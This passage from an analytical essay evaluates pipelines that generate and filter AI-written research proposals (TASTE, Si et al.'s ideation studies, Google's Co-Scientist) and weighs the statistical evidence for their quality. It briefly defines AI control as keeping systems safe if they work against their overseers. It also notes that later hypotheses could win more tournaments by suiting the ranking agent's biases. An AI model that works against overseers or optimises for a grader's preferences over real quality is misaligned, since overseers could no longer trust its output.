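The similarity scorer had access to all the human proposals, but the generator was given summaries of only two, neither related to the question at hand. Baig and colleagues did this so that the generator could learn roughly how ambitious and practical a good proposal is but could not copy one.

This separation is easy to maintain with a filter, because the generator never reads the filter's output, but it would have been much harder with a critic. A proposal scores 4 on the similarity scale if it is heading towards the same goal as a human proposal but lacks a key insight. A helpful critic would supply that insight and the next draft would include it, so the team would no longer know whether the model could have found the idea by itself.

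Telling the critic not to reveal the human proposals would reduce the leak, but probably wouldn't stop it. Even a comment that the draft should address a different stage of training narrows the generator's search. A generator that received only the similarity score after each draft could still move towards the hidden proposal by trial and error. A filter can therefore use confidential or unpublished material, or an answer key, where a critic would reveal it.

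The hidden proposals also make the pipeline look better than it would be on a new question. Each question came from a human proposal or from the team, and the scorer could check whether the model had arrived at something similar. An excellent idea unlike any of the 93 human proposals would have scored badly. Baig and colleagues note that suitable reference proposals may not exist in practical use. They also judged that selecting for similarity improved quality but made the proposals less novel compared with the human ones.

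### How the proposals fared

Baig and colleagues had researchers compare proposals from the pipeline with proposals from Opus 4.6 alone. The pipeline's proposals won about half of these comparisons, and also about half of those against paraphrased human proposals. All of the proposals were about 500 words long, nearly twice as long as those in the benchmark.

It would be wrong to conclude that the pipeline added nothing, or that the model writes proposals as well as full-time researchers do. The raters agreed with one another only about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Suppose the pipeline's proposal is really better in a share w of pairs, and a rater identifies the better one with probability a. The pipeline then wins

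w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

of the comparisons. If a is one half, this is one half whatever w is. Even if the raters were slightly better than that, a large advantage would be hard to see. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 52% of pairs, and a pipeline that was really better in 80% of pairs would win only 56% of their comparisons.

The raters in this test did not discuss their judgements or state how confident they were, the steps that raised agreement in the main study. The team had also adjusted the prompts to make the compared texts similar in style, and thinks this may have unfairly helped the model-written ones. The results did not change when the team excluded the comparisons where it suspected this had happened.

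The main study's scores run from 1 (typical model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). A 3 is the level of a research scholar, and a 4 is that of a research scholar on a good day. The table shows all 1,071 overall scores for the 135 proposals.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scores | 145 | 379 | 397 | 130 | 20 |
| Share | 14% | 35% | 37% | 12% | 2% |

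150 scores, or 14%, were 4 or 5, and only another 14% were 1, the level of typical model output. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not score any unfiltered proposals on the same scale. They relied on their own impression of a typical model idea, and an ordinary answer from Opus 4.6 might also have scored above 1. The total number of scores is close to 135 × 4 × 2, which suggests that it includes each researcher's scores from both before and after discussion. If so, there were only about half as many separate judgements.

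In December 2025, before this study, the team had run a blind trial with a different system, which generated 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their overseers. People filtered the proposals. One team member read all 40 and chose three, and the other two members picked two of those. The team changed the format, made small edits to the style, and entered both in the first selection round for the next group of fellows, where they competed with researchers' proposals. The selectors were not told that a model had written the two proposals, and none of them noticed.

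One proposal came 37th of 74 and the other came last. Two entries picked at random would include the last-placed one less than 3% of the time, so although two entries can't show much, the result hints that these proposals were weaker than the human ones. It also suggests that the average of the 40 candidates was well below the middle of the human field. A perfect filter's two choices from 40 would be about 1.95σ better than the average candidate, yet these two finished in the middle and at the bottom.

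Baig and colleagues take a more favourable view, based also on the high scores in the main study and other comments they received. They believe that people who put some effort into the prompts and then select from the results can get proposals that researchers with up to 30 minutes to read them consider comparable to human ones. They attribute this partly to the models' real ability and partly to the limits of quick reviews.

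### Critiques that divided the judges

The LMCA dataset of rated critiques also came partly from over-generation. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. Cooper and colleagues picked some of these by hand from a larger pool, choosing among critiques that their model judges rated highly and also among those on which the judges disagreed most.

Choosing critiques that judges disagree about is useful for building a test, because at least one judge must have got each of them wrong, but it is an unreliable way to find the best critiques. A strong and obvious objection would get high marks from every judge and be discarded, while a fluent but confused one might be kept. The weakness of many model-written critiques in the dataset is therefore poor evidence of how well the models argue.

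The critiques chosen for their high ratings are closer to the output of best-of-N. Cooper and colleagues say that some of these deserved their ratings and some did not, but they don't report the proportions, which would have shown how often a judge's top-rated critique from a large pool is good. The dataset needed the human check at the end, and a system that returned the top-rated critiques without one would have passed the judges' mistakes on to the user.

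### Thousands of ideas, few of them different

An older study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), used a much larger pool of ideas. Its system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, to propose research projects on prompting language models. For each of seven topics, the system gathered related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, because the researchers hoped a few would be outstanding. Each prompt contained ten randomly chosen papers, the titles of the ideas so far and an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

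Most of the 4,000 ideas were duplicates anyway. Si and colleagues converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted it as a duplicate if it was too similar to an earlier one. Only about 200 passed, and new ideas became steadily rarer as the pool grew. If idea quality is normally distributed, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be about 3.6σ above average, and the best of 200 about 2.75σ. Duplication therefore removed about a quarter of the possible gain over an average idea, while the system still had to generate all 4,000. The count depends on the similarity threshold, which the team set after inspecting examples.

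The next stage expanded the ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament. In each of five rounds, Claude compared pairs of proposals with similar scores and gave the winner of each pair a point. To check this ranking method, the team converted 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into the same proposal format. Claude could tell an accepted paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time.

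The ranker did far worse on the new ideas than on submitted papers. Si and colleagues took the quarter of ideas that expert reviewers had scored highest and the quarter they had scored lowest, and the ranker put 53.3% of them in the correct half. The reviewers did little better at predicting one another, at 56.1%. A filter can pass a sensible validation test and still do little better than chance on the material it has to filter. Submitted papers come from projects that somebody considered worth carrying out, and they probably vary in more recognisable ways than one model's ideas on one topic. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or their reviews during training.

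The study compared two filters on the same pool of ideas, which most pipeline reports don't do. The ranker chose 49 ideas and Chenglei Si chose 49 by hand, with only 17 ideas in both sets. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the ranker's choices an average overall score of 4.83 out of 10, Si's choices 5.32, and ideas by human experts 4.69. The gap between the two filters is about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that a better filter would have found better ideas in the pool. The study didn't include randomly chosen ideas, so it can't show whether the ranker was better than no filter.

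The main result was that reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than the experts' ideas, at 5.62 against 4.86 when the ranker chose the model's ideas. The experts may not have submitted their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

### Carrying the ideas out

A proposal that reads well may still fail as a project. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a study in which 43 researchers each chose a topic and were given a random idea on it from the earlier study. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether a person or a model had produced the idea. The table gives the ideas' average scores out of 10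 before and after this work.

| Source of idea | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Language model (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell far more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures that both studies used, and the differences in the size of the drop are statistically significant. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be chance.

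Luck may also explain some of the drop. In the first study, the model's ideas had an average effectiveness score of about 5.5, whichever filter chose them. The 24 ideas that researchers carried out averaged 6.0, so reviewers may have been generous to this group. That could explain about half a point of the nearly two-point drop. The rest suggests that the model's ideas had features that appeal to a reader but don't make an experiment work.

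Filters and critics both judge a proposal by reading it, but Si and colleagues found that scores given before the ideas were carried out mostly correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. For the model's ideas, excitement scores before and after had a moderately negative correlation. A filter that matched the first reviewers perfectly would therefore have improved the final results little. A critic that matched them could have made every draft more exciting to read without improving its prospects.

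### A tournament with debate and revision

Google's Co-Scientist adds criticism and revision to a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a group of agents, all built on Google's Gemini model, that work on a scientist's research goal at the same time:

- The generation agent proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
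- The reflection agent reviews them and can search the web.
- The ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament and gives each an Elo rating. Its prompt asks for a debate about their merits.
- The evolution agent rewrites hypotheses to improve them.
- The proximity agent works out which hypotheses are related, and the meta-review agent provides an overall analysis.

The tournament filters hypotheses by ranking them. It also provides feedback, since the system looks for patterns in wins and losses and uses them in later rounds. Scientists can add their own ideas or comment on the system's at any point.

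Gottweis and colleagues tracked the Elo ratings of hypotheses for 203 research goals. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest, and found that both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from group to group. Over-generation alone can't explain the rise, because the groups were the same size and independent drafts would have shown no upward trend. Something in the loop was making later hypotheses more successful in the tournament.

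It is less clear whether the later hypotheses were better science, because the ratings came from the system's own ranking agent. Later hypotheses benefited from feedback about what wins, so they could win more often by suiting that agent's preferences. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not optimise the Elo rating directly. It still learns from the tournament indirectly, which is enough for a shared bias to raise the ratings.

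On 15 difficult goals written by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist eventually earned higher Elo ratings than the experts' own best guesses and than single models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. These ratings came from the same tournament that Co-Scientist uses to rank its own hypotheses. The newer reasoning models came fairly close with much less computation. A fairer comparison would have generated a large pool of hypotheses with one of those models and filtered them with the same tournament, using as much computation in total as a Co-Scientist run.

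Experts also compared Co-Scientist with other AI systems in a blind evaluation of 11 biomedical problems, so this test did not rely on the system's own ratings. They gave Co-Scientist the highest average ratings for novelty and impact and preferred it overall. The sample is small, and the error bars show probable errors, which by definition miss the true value half the time.

The team also tested the system by varying individual parts. Rewriting by the evolution agent substantially improved the hypotheses. Web search kept the reflection agent from passing ideas that seemed novel but were implausible. The debate prompt improved the rankings and made them less dependent on the order of presentation. These tests suggest that revision and filtering each helped, and that search helped because it brought in facts from outside the model, as test results do when a model writes programs.

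Laboratory experiments then tested some of the hypotheses. Co-Scientist helped to identify existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that killed leukaemia cells, and it proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis that showed promise in miniature livers grown from human cells. In a third case, researchers asked it how a certain type of mobile DNA comes to exist in several species of bacteria. It proposed that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to reach new hosts, which the researchers had already found but not published. As with the hidden proposals in TASTE, people already knew a good answer that the generator had no access to.

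These results are much stronger evidence of quality than any rating of a text. But scientists took part in all three cases, and a successful experiment can't show whether the useful hypothesis was among the first drafts, whether revision produced it, or whether an expert recognised it in a long list.

### The missing comparison arms

A pipeline that produces good proposals may owe them to its model, its prompts, its filter, its revisions or the people who help it. To separate these, a study needs comparison arms, meaning groups of proposals that differ in only one of those respects. For a pipeline like the one behind TASTE, a useful set would have three arms for each question:

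- a random proposal from the pool;
- the proposal that the filter chose from the same pool;
- the random proposal after rounds of criticism and revision that cost as much as drafting and filtering the pool.

All three arms would go through the same final editing, or none would. Comparing the unfiltered and filtered arms would measure what the filter adds, and comparing the filtered and feedback arms would show how filtering and feedback differ at matched compute. A fourth arm, with revisions but no comments, would show how much of the critic's gain came from rewriting alone. No pipeline described here has been tested this way, although the two filters of Si and colleagues and the component tests in Co-Scientist each supply part of the comparison.

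Such a comparison would be feasible. Scores in the TASTE study have a standard deviation of about 0.94 points. With one score per proposal, a study would need about 150 proposals in each arm, or 450 scores for three arms, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference at the 5% significance level. The ten researchers gave roughly 540 scores in each of their two rounds. That many scores can reveal an average difference even if the raters often disagree about individual proposals, as long as their judgements are better than guesses.

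Testing how the proposals turn out in practice takes far more work. The follow-up by Si and colleagues took more than 4,400 hours of research work and still did not settle which group of ideas was better in the end. For short arguments, models could do most of the grading. Cooper and colleagues already use one model to rate another's new arguments, and they hope to add a measure of argument writing to their index. Running all the arms through such a procedure would require little beyond the model calls. The grader would have to be a different model from the filter and the critic, and experts would have to check a sample of its ratings.
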